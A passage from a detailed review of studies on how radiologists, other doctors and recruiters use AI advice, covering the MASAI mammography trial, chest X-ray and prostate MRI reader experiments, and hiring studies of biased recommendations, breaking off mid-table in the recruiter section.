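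The improvement in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. The remaining 65 all raise the measured sensitivity, but some may reflect chance. Others may be cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Some may never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment.

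Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about unnecessary treatment. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive kind of early growth did not increase. The next screening round should show how many of the others double reading would have caught anyway. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that later rounds and cost-effectiveness still need study.

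### What the trial adds to a reader study

A reader study could not have raised the question about those 65 cancers, because its researchers choose the cancers in advance. They can count how many a radiologist finds, but not what happens to women whose cancers nobody finds, or whether the AI finds cancers that were not in the records. MASAI could measure both because it followed everyone who attended screening, whatever the radiologist decided.

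The trial also kept prevalence at its natural level, and the women its radiologists recalled would go through real tests. These conditions matter a lot. Specificity in the trial was 98.5%, whereas radiologists in the reader study that the European recommendations describe correctly cleared fewer than 80% of healthy cases. Differences between countries and in case difficulty explain some of that gap, but an AI that helps radiologists who recall one healthy woman in five might not help those who recall one or two in a hundred. Unlike the consortium's records on CAD, the trial also used random assignment, so case difficulty should have been about equal in both groups.

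Evans and colleagues measured a difference with 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, whereas the MASAI screening trial needed over 100,000 women and years of follow-up.

MASAI is less informative about how an individual radiologist uses advice. It compared double reading with an arrangement that changed the number of readers, gave them a risk score and marked suspicious areas, so the additional cancers could have come from any of these changes. The radiologists also knew which group each mammogram belonged to, and the trial used only one AI system and one manufacturer's mammography machines.

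The risk score may have helped partly by sorting mammograms into groups with different rates of cancer. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of mammograms contained 80% of the cancers. Cancer would then be eight times as common in that group as in the whole programme, and a radiologist who knew this would have reason to lower the threshold for recall. In the remaining nine-tenths, cancer would be less than a quarter as common as in the whole programme, and a single radiologist might be more likely to miss it. The overall result suggests that any such harm was smaller than the benefit, but the trial did not test whether these differences in prevalence affected the radiologists' decisions.

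### Other programmes

MASAI is the only randomised trial in the review by Ciurescu and colleagues. The review covers studies published up to the end of 2025, so it leaves out MASAI's interval-cancer results. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled MASAI with two trials in which each mammogram went through both kinds of reading, and found an average increase of 13% in cancers found, with a range from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. Non-randomised studies gave a more precise estimate of 22%. The reviewers give more weight to the randomised evidence because differences between the women or clinics could have inflated the 22% figure.

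A Spanish trial went further than MASAI in replacing human readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, it included 31,301 women, and no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI classed as low-risk. Cancer.fr reports that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers found rose by 15.2%. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed to show that they had stayed acceptably close to the usual rate. This problem did not appear in Sweden, so a screening programme cannot assume that one way of using AI will perform like another.

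A much larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will take three years and cost £10 million. At the Swedish rate, that many women would have more than 1,000 interval cancers, compared with 175 in MASAI. If the trial splits the women evenly between reading with and without AI, that should be just about enough cancers to tell a real 12% reduction from chance.

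## Chest X-rays: advice given to radiologists and to other doctors

The mammography studies involved only radiologists. Emergency doctors and internal medicine specialists also read chest X-rays, often at night or weekends when no radiologist is available. Researchers can therefore give the same images and advice to two groups of doctors with different amounts of training in the task. The studies of courts, fraud and lending did not include this comparison.

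### Right and wrong advice

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice containing findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two, which the researchers picked at random for each participant.

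Human experts had prepared all the advice. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers told participants that both sources performed as well as experts in the field, so only the label differed.

Participants rated the advice on a seven-point scale. Radiologists rated it 0.53 points lower when it was labelled as coming from the AI (p = 0.001). The other doctors rated it 0.22 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over an algorithm's. But they analysed the two groups separately, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.22 could also be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in how they rated incorrect advice. Radiologists rated it one point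 lower than correct advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower.

Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or from a colleague had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but they followed it about as often.

Wrong advice made a large difference to both groups:

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
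|---|---|---|
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rejected one | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected neither | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Average share of wrong advice rejected | 50% | 38% |
| Accuracy lost when advice was wrong instead of right | 40 points | 38 points |

These figures imply that radiologists were correct about 90% of the time when the advice was correct and 50% when it was wrong, compared with about 75% and 38% for the other doctors. Radiologists were more accurate in both cases, but their accuracy depended on the advice about as much as the other doctors' did.

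The 50% and 38% figures call for some caution. The researchers counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor replaced it with another mistake, so the true accuracy may be lower. Wrong advice did not cause all of the errors, but we can't tell how many it did cause because participants gave no answer before seeing the advice. Two of the cases where wrong advice did the most harm to accuracy involved the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs, where doctors often miss disease even without wrong advice.

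The study took only 10 to 15 minutes and the reward was entry into a raffle, so participants may have checked the advice less carefully than they would for a real patient. Most were also under 35, and less experienced doctors may be more inclined to rely on advice.

### Arrows on the image

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave the same cases to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, this time with only correct advice. For half of each participant's cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area supporting the suggested diagnosis. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

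The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency medicine doctors (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). With arrows and the AI label, the internal and emergency medicine doctors reached 86.8% and the radiologists 94.6%. The radiologists had less room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest case.

The paper's title emphasises the benefit to doctors who are not radiologists, and the experiment provides some evidence of this. But it does not show that these doctors gained more than the radiologists did, since the difference between 5.7 and 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues had planned for 128 participants in each group and acknowledge that they may have missed small effects.

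A bigger problem is that an accurate diagnosis in this experiment meant agreeing with the advice. The arrows could have raised the score either by helping doctors see the disease or by making them more willing to accept any advice. The researchers cite earlier work in which explanations increased reliance even on wrong advice. A hospital would need to repeat the experiment with some wrong advice before concluding that arrows make diagnosis safer.

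The radiologists' aversion to AI advice did not reappear. In both groups, the label changed the average rating by less than 0.05 points. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants had marked the AI down because they saw it make mistakes. The ratings of right advice without arrows fit this explanation:

| Label on the advice | 2021, with some wrong advice | 2023, with none |
|---|---|---|
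| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Human radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Participants who had also seen wrong advice gave lower ratings to the AI, even when it was right, but not to the human radiologist. If the mistakes caused this difference, doctors in an experiment with a flawless AI will rate it more highly than they would rate a real one. The evidence is indirect because it compares different samples of doctors, two years apart.

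### AI predictions and clinical histories

Every participant in these experiments received advice, so the results cannot show whether the advice helped or hurt. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for American hospitals, so the experiment resembled their normal work. The radiologists in the experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

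The X-rays came from 324 past patients. CheXpert, an academic AI system from 2019, estimated the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these predictions and, separately, whether they saw the clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

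The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, with 15 patients in each of the four combinations of AI and history.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients under all four combinations, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

In the last two versions, the researchers could see how a radiologist's judgment of the same patient changed. Most of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

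The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical histories brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the experts' judgment. Some of this gain may be because the five experts had read the same histories, which would make radiologists who also read them more likely to agree with the experts.

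The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Its predictions helped when they put the probability of an abnormality near zero, but did harm when the probability was intermediate. They improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the abnormality was absent.

Someone who used the predictions correctly would do at least as well on average with them as without, even when the AI was unsure. The losses therefore suggest that radiologists were combining the AI's evidence with their own in the wrong way.

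### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Their model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

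The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know.

The first error, automation neglect, is giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own (b is less than d). In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. The second error, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own evidence, although both come largely from the same X-ray.

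To illustrate the second error, suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a certain lung disease. The radiologist looks for a particular shadow on the X-ray, and the AI gives each patient a 6%, 33% or 67% probability of having the disease.

| AI's prediction | Shadow, disease | Shadow, no disease | No shadow, disease | No shadow, no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 50 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
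| 6% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 630 |

The radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray. Of the 300 patients with a shadow, 150 have the disease, so the radiologist's estimate is 50%. The AI then predicts a 33% chance of disease. Of the 150 patients with both a shadow and this prediction, 50 have the disease, so the correct estimate is now 33%.

A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence instead compares it with the 20% of all patients who have the disease. A prediction of 33% then seems to make the disease more likely, because it doubles the odds from 0.25 to 0.5. Doubling the radiologist's own odds of 1 gives odds of 2, or a probability of 67%. The estimate should have gone down, because 33% is a low prediction for a patient with a shadow. It went up because the radiologist counted the shadow twice, once in their own estimate and once through the AI's prediction, which had already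 taken it into account.

The next table adds the first error, using the estimated weight of 0.26:

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Odds multiplied by | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.5 | 33% |
| With too little weight | 0.5^0.26 = 0.84 | 46% |
| As independent evidence | 2 | 67% |
| With both errors | 2^0.26 = 1.20 | 54% |

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough. On its own, this error wastes useful information but leaves the radiologist no worse off than without the AI. Treating the prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading can do harm, although giving the AI too little weight limits that harm. In this example, persuading the radiologist to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse unless the radiologist also stopped counting the shadow twice.

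The experiment produced the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what the second error would do to them, and measured how far radiologists' estimates were from the experts' judgment:

| Expected effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the experts' judgment |
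|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without overshooting | 24.7% | 11.1 points closer |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 53.8% | 3.3 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | 4.3 points further away |

The three changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their shares, which explains how radiologists could respond to the AI without becoming more accurate on average.

The researchers inferred the two errors from radiologists' answers and did not observe their reasoning. The model with both errors fitted the answers better than the alternatives they tried, but they had not registered this analysis in advance. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Participants had seen only 50 example predictions before they started, and longer experience with one system might teach them when its predictions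 add something new.

If the errors persist, helping radiologists may not be the best use of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This conclusion depends on the system and on how people use it. AI-supported reading did find more cancers in the Swedish mammography trial, but that trial also changed the number of readers.

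### Which radiologists gain from AI

An average of zero could also hide differences between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024, Nature Medicine) examined these differences among 140 participants in the same experiment. The study measured how far each radiologist's probabilities were from the experts' judgment, on a scale from 0 to 100, across 15 kinds of finding. With the AI, some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3. Without it, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI could noticeably change how accurate a radiologist was relative to colleagues.

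Yu and colleagues found that years in practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from the AI. When they used all three to divide the radiologists by expected gain, the group expected to gain more improved by an average of 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09. The margins of error are wide enough that experience could have a moderate effect, but a hospital could not use these three factors to choose which radiologists should have the AI.

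When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill on one set of patients and their improvement with AI on another, they found no significant link between the two. A simpler analysis that uses the same readings for both measurements appears to show that weaker radiologists gain the most. Some of that apparent gain is regression to the mean, because a radiologist who was unlucky with a few difficult patients in the session without AI would probably have done better the next time anyway. Radiologists who were better without the AI were generally still better with it.

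The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the experts' judgment, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points away, their error rose by about 17 points, although this happened in only 371 readings. Evidently, radiologists did not reliably notice even very bad predictions.

The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the same conclusion. More experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses, but neither years of experience nor any other characteristic the researchers measured, such as knowledge of AI or attitudes towards it, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

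### What "expert" has to mean

Gaube and colleagues call radiologists "task experts" and doctors in internal and emergency medicine "non-task experts", because the latter have had little formal training in reading medical images. These doctors often look at chest X-rays, and a survey that sorted studies by whether participants were professionals would probably count them as experts too. The results of the 2021 experiment support the distinction, since radiologists were more accurate than the other doctors by about 15 percentage points when the advice was right and 13 when it was wrong. Reporting only the average for "physicians" would have hidden this difference.

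For a study of X-ray reading, an expert therefore has to be skilled at reading X-rays, which a medical degree does not guarantee. Even the title of radiologist is only a rough guide to skill. Without AI, the radiologists whom Yu and colleagues studied had sensitivities ranging from 20.0% to 92.7%. Some of that range reflects chance differences in the patients each one saw, but it is too wide for a researcher to assume that all radiologists are equally skilled. Skill may also not carry over from one kind of image to another, such as from chest X-rays to prostate scans. It is safest to measure how well participants perform without advice on cases like those in the study, which neither of the experiments by Gaube and colleagues did.

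The most skilled participants are not always the right ones to recruit. If a hospital wants an AI for nights when no radiologist is available, the emergency doctors on duty will be the ones using it. In the 2021 experiment, radiologists rejected half of the wrong advice, but the other doctors rejected only 38%. Testing only radiologists would therefore make relying on emergency doctors to catch the AI's mistakes look safer than it is.

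## Prostate scans: specialists repeat an experiment usually run on online workers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 survey, ran the usual crowdworker experiment with radiologists to find out whether results from crowdworkers also hold for specialists. The radiologists answered before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards.

Participants looked at magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of a man's prostate and decided whether he had clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer aggressive enough that doctors would normally consider treating it. Even experienced radiologists often disagree about these scans. Biopsies had established the correct answer for every case.

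Eight practising radiologists took part in two studies. In the first, each read 75 scans, 23 of them from men with cancer. They gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's verdict with an outline around any suspected tumour, and then gave a final answer. The second study took place at least 30 days later, so that they would forget the cases. Each read 100 scans, 32 of them from men with cancer. Half of the 100 scans came from the first study. Before starting, they saw how accurate they had been alone and with the AI, and how accurate the AI had been. This time they saw the AI's verdict from the start and gave only one answer for each scan.

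| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: accuracy | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| First study: average of sensitivity and specificity | 67.4% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| Second study: accuracy | Not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| Second study: average of sensitivity and specificity | Not measured | 73.2% | 79.0% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here, as it was for violent rearrest, because calling all 75 scans in the first study clear would have matched the AI's 69.3%. The same answers would score only 50% on the average of sensitivity and specificity. On both measures, the radiologists did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, which is augmentation without synergy.

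### How firm the pattern is

The improvement in the first study was 18 of 600 readings, which Chen and colleagues report as significant (p = 0.009). Switching to the AI's answer corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 8, and one radiologist dropped a correct answer three times even though the AI agreed with it. The shortfall against the AI was not significant in the first study (p = 0.10) but was in the second (p = 0.003).

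These tests make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat each of the 600 readings as if it came from a different patient. The readings cover only 75 scans, and the AI gave one verdict on each. With 52 correct out of 75, the AI's accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The paper's interval is less than half as wide.

A much larger reader study also found that doctors did better with AI than without it, and that the AI did best alone. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, recruited 61 doctors from 53 centres in 17 countries. Each doctor read 60 of the 360 scans, both with and without AI. The AUC was 0.882 for the doctors alone, 0.916 for the doctors with AI and 0.947 for the AI alone. With AI, the doctors' average of sensitivity and specificity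 rose from 70.5% to 73.5%, a gain similar to that of the eight radiologists.

Other studies of experts have found different patterns. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) tested a commercial system with six readers and 100 patients and found no significant benefit from the AI (AUC 0.87 with it and 0.86 without). By contrast, in *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), pathologists graded how aggressive cancers looked in tissue samples, and their median score with AI was higher than both their unaided score and the AI's.

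### Under-reliance in radiologists and crowdworkers

Chen and colleagues blame the shortfall on under-reliance and call it similar to earlier results from crowdworkers, but they give no crowdworker figures. Their counts make a comparison possible. In the first study, the radiologist's first answer differed from the AI's in 181 readings. The AI was right in 109 of them and the radiologist in 72. The table compares the radiologists with the crowdworkers who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues.

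| | Crowdworkers, AI verdict only | Crowdworkers, verdict and highlighted words | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 30% | 39% | 29 / 109 = 27% |
| Right first answers kept after wrong advice | 72% | About 72% | 64 / 72 = 89% |

The radiologists rejected good advice about as often as the crowdworkers did, but bad advice misled them much less often. Predictions based on the crowdworker figures would therefore have been about right for the radiologists' under-reliance but too high for their over-reliance. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, also found that doctors rarely abandoned a correct judgment to match a wrong AI output. Their study covered 646 men but had only four readers.

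The two groups probably had different reasons for ignoring good advice. The crowdworkers had little basis for judging either answer, whereas the radiologists said that the AI flagged healthy tissue, missed tumours in the transition zone (the inner part of the prostate) and performed badly on poor-quality images. On average, the radiologists rated its accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second, when they had seen figures on its performance and their own.

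These complaints may have been fair, but they did not help the radiologists pick the right cases to overrule the AI. When they kept a first answer that differed from the AI's, they were right 44% of the time. Switching to the AI's answer every time would have gained them only 16 more correct answers out of 600, because the AI was often wrong in these cases too. Choosing correctly between the two answers every time would have raised their accuracy to 81%. The radiologists scored below the AI because they were reluctant to follow it, but most of the possible improvement would have come from knowing when to follow it. Radiologists reading chest X-rays also gave an AI's evidence too little weight, though the prostate study's yes-or-no answers cannot show whether its radiologists counted the same evidence twice.

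The design also limited what the radiologists could add. They worked from the same three types of image as the AI, whereas the doctors in the study by Twilt and colleagues also had each man's age and the result of a blood test for prostate cancer.

### Feedback and earlier advice

The radiologists' accuracy with the AI rose from 66.2% in the first study to 69.6% in the second, but this is weak evidence that the feedback worked, because the new scans in the second study were easier. The AI was right on 41 of the 50 new scans and 35 of the 50 repeated ones. On the repeated scans, the radiologists' accuracy with the AI was 65.7% the first time and 64.7% the second.

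The feedback may still have had some effect. Chen and colleagues introduced it when they also began showing the AI's verdict from the start, so harm from one change could have offset a benefit from the other. Testing them separately would have required more groups, which is difficult with eight people.

Chen's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (2025), reanalysed the repeated scans using the framework of Guo and colleagues. In the first study, seven radiologists sided with the AI in 6% to 21% of disagreements, and the eighth did so in 75%. In the second, all eight sided with it in 36% to 57%. They apparently followed the AI much more often without becoming more accurate.

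Part of that increase may not be reliance, because a radiologist who reads a difficult scan twice may change the diagnosis without any advice. The second study collected no first answers, so Chen used the unaided answers from the first study, which were at least a month old. If the radiologists had kept every answer that the AI agreed with and switched in half of the disagreements, they would have matched the AI on about 85% of scans. In the second study they matched it on 78%, although half of those scans were new. That suggests they also changed their answers on some scans where they had originally agreed with the AI.

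### Combining several answers

Chen and colleagues also took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final answers. In the first study, the vote was right on 55 of the 75 scans and the AI on 52. In the second, the vote was right on 75 of 100 and the AI on 76.

The paper reports the three-scan lead as significant (p = 0.046), but this test has the same flaw as the others. In the most favourable case for the vote, only one of the two was right on just three scans, and each time it was the vote. If the vote and the AI were equally good, chance would still produce that result one time in eight. The result is a reason to test voting on more scans. A hospital would also have to decide whether a gain of this size justifies paying eight radiologists to read every scan.

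Chen proposes diagnosing cancer only when a single radiologist and the AI both detect it. In the first study, this rule would have been correct on about 74% of the 75 scans, more often than the AI alone, because it avoids false alarms. But it would have missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 17% for the AI alone. Chen found the rule by analysing these same readings, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

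### What carries over from crowdworkers

The order of the three scores was the same for radiologists as for crowdworkers, but this is weak evidence that the two groups think about advice in the same way. The same order would appear in almost any group that is less accurate than the AI and follows it only some of the time. People who switched to the AI's answer at random would, on average, score between their own accuracy and the AI's. The radiologists chose somewhat better than that, since 78% of their switches to the AI were correct, compared with the 60% expected from random switching.

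The size of the benefit is harder to predict. In the hotel-review experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, AI advice closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the crowdworkers' accuracy and the AI's. For the eight radiologists, AI advice closed about half of the gap. The benefit also varies among doctors. Twilt and colleagues counted readers as experts if they had read over 1,000 prostate scans in total and more than 200 a year. AI raised the experts' AUC by 0.018 and the other readers' by 0.053. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know how much it would help its own staff, and a crowdworker experiment cannot show that.

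One of the eight readers disagreed with the AI on only 8 of the 75 scans and switched to its answer in six of those cases, whereas the others disagreed on between 22 and 29 and seldom switched. With so few people, one unusual reader noticeably changes the average, and it is impossible to tell whether such readers are one in eight or one in fifty. The eight were also volunteers, who may be more interested in AI than most radiologists. Chen and colleagues could not give the same scans to crowdworkers, so differences in the task and the AI could explain some of the contrast between the two groups.

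### What the study required

Much of the material was free, including the scans, which came from a public collection of 1,500 cases. The researchers trained an existing type of model on 1,211 of them. They built the interface on software for teaching prostate cancer diagnosis, so that radiologists could scroll through the images and draw around suspected tumours in a web browser. One of the eight radiologists used the drawing tool incorrectly, and the researchers had to drop that person's results from the analysis of individual tumours in the first study.

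The team relied on medical contacts to find readers. It included medical researchers at the University of Chicago and the University of Michigan. The team handed out forms at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America and asked participants to refer colleagues. Four of the eight readers worked in the United States, three in Turkey and one in Italy. The co-authors at Turkish and Italian hospitals may have been among the eight.

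At the median time per scan, each radiologist needed only about three hours to read the scans for each study, or about 50 hours for all eight radiologists across both studies.

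## Hiring: stand-in tasks and professional recruiters

The prostate researchers could check diagnoses against biopsies, but no comparable test exists for hiring decisions. Hiring researchers have therefore either given participants a stand-in task with a known answer or followed real applicants through a firm and accepted a partial measure of success.

### Why hiring is hard to score

An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, much as a court never sees how a person on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. If a firm hires 10 of 100 applicants and 8 do well, it knows it made two bad hires, but not how many of the 90 it rejected would have done well too.

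Recruiters also seldom make the final hiring decision. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which a recruiter draws up a shortlist and a hiring manager, often from the team with the vacancy, then interviews the shortlisted candidates and decides. A recruiter can succeed by predicting whom the manager will like, which is not quite the same as predicting who will do the job well.

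Even with complete records, researchers would have to choose what counts as a good hire. They might count people who stay for a month, people who produce a lot, or people who hold a senior post a year later. These measures can conflict, since an excellent employee may leave within weeks for a better offer.

Bias is easier to test than accuracy. A researcher can put different names on equally good CVs and see whether people choose them equally often, without knowing who would do the job best. A study can therefore provide good evidence about bias and none about accuracy, or the reverse.

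### Guessing a person's occupation

In one stand-in task, participants read a short biography and guess the person's occupation. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, chose it because it requires no special knowledge and somewhat resembles the use of AI in human resources. They suspected that researchers were themselves causing over-reliance by giving participants so many cases in a row, typically 20 to 50, that the participants stopped paying attention.

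The 47 participants came from university mailing lists and a website for recruiting survey participants. Each person read 50 biographies and chose one of five occupations for each, with a simple model's prediction on the screen. The prediction was wrong for one biography in every five. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Within each group, some also saw the words that had most influenced the model.

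Over-reliance grew among participants who did everything in one sitting. On the fitted trend, they accepted about 47% of the wrong predictions at the start and 60% by the end, while their time on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Short sessions did not clearly help, and by one analysis the participants assigned to them relied on the model more. Those participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the design may not have spared them much effort. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people accepted more wrong predictions because they were tired or because they had come to trust the model.

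The experiment can measure accuracy because every biography has a correct answer, but recruiters rarely need help identifying an applicant's occupation. A CV normally states it, and the recruiter has to judge how well the applicant would do the job. The experiment did not test bias.

Its concern about long series also applies less to hiring than to most other fields. Recruiters read applications in long series, and in one experiment by Aka and colleagues a single recruiter had 266 candidates to review. If long series cause over-reliance, a study of recruiters should probably use them.

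### Choosing among equally good CVs

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to real hiring. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, paid each $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and had usable answers from 528. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were men with similarly good work histories, two of them white and two from one other group (black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and memberships of student and cultural associations indicated their race.

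Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations. One set was neutral, recommending one white and one non-white candidate. Another moderately favoured either white or non-white candidates, with the strength of the bias based on how much real language models favoured white candidates when ranking the same kind of CVs. The third recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer.

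| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and an extreme one nearly as closely. Results for low-paid jobs were similar at the extremes, with participants choosing mostly white candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates and 14% of the time when it recommended only non-white ones. Even participants who called the recommendations poor largely followed them.

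The 90% figure counts "mostly white" selections. Participants chose three of the four suitable candidates, so these selections had two white candidates and one non-white one. Without AI, each suitable candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI recommended only white candidates, the chance was about 95% for a white candidate and 55% for a non-white one. The disparity is large, but non-white candidates were still more likely than not to get an interview.

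Because the candidates were equally good, the experiment is strong evidence that biased advice can bias people's choices. It cannot measure accuracy, because no choice among the four was a mistake. A participant with no reason to prefer one candidate might sensibly let the AI break the tie, but a recruiter comparing candidates who differ would have more grounds for overruling it. Each participant also saw only two sets of biased recommendations, so the pattern was hard to notice. Someone who used the same system for months would be more likely to notice it.

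As a possible remedy, the researchers also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. These participants' choices followed stereotypes less, by about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the result is tentative and needs further research.

Participants' experience of hiring or managing staff did not predict how they responded to the AI. This is weak evidence about recruiters, because participants most often reported having "a small amount" of such experience. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced hiring professionals. The headline of a trade article by Norton (2026) nevertheless attributes the behavior to recruiters: *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

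Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission had already run an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), participants largely ignored the advice. The Lab later reported (2025) that they were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, and that the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it.

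The professionals seem to have followed AI much less than the crowdworkers did, but they did not reject the biased advice in particular. Experience may not explain the difference, because the countries and tasks also differed. Still, an employer who relied on the crowdworker result would expect a biased AI to determine nearly every shortlist, which is much more influence than the European result suggests. Neither result suggests that human review reliably removes the bias.

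### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To measure accuracy in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua needed professional recruiters and applications with a known right answer. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They believed they were screening real applicants for a client's software engineering job. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, and told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability.

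Each recruiter assessed 44 applications. The first 12 were for practice, with feedback after every answer, and the analysis covers the other 32. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions of it, and those with AI knew how accurate their version was. In the table, the figures for recruiters with AI are adjusted for differences in their backgrounds.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
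|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
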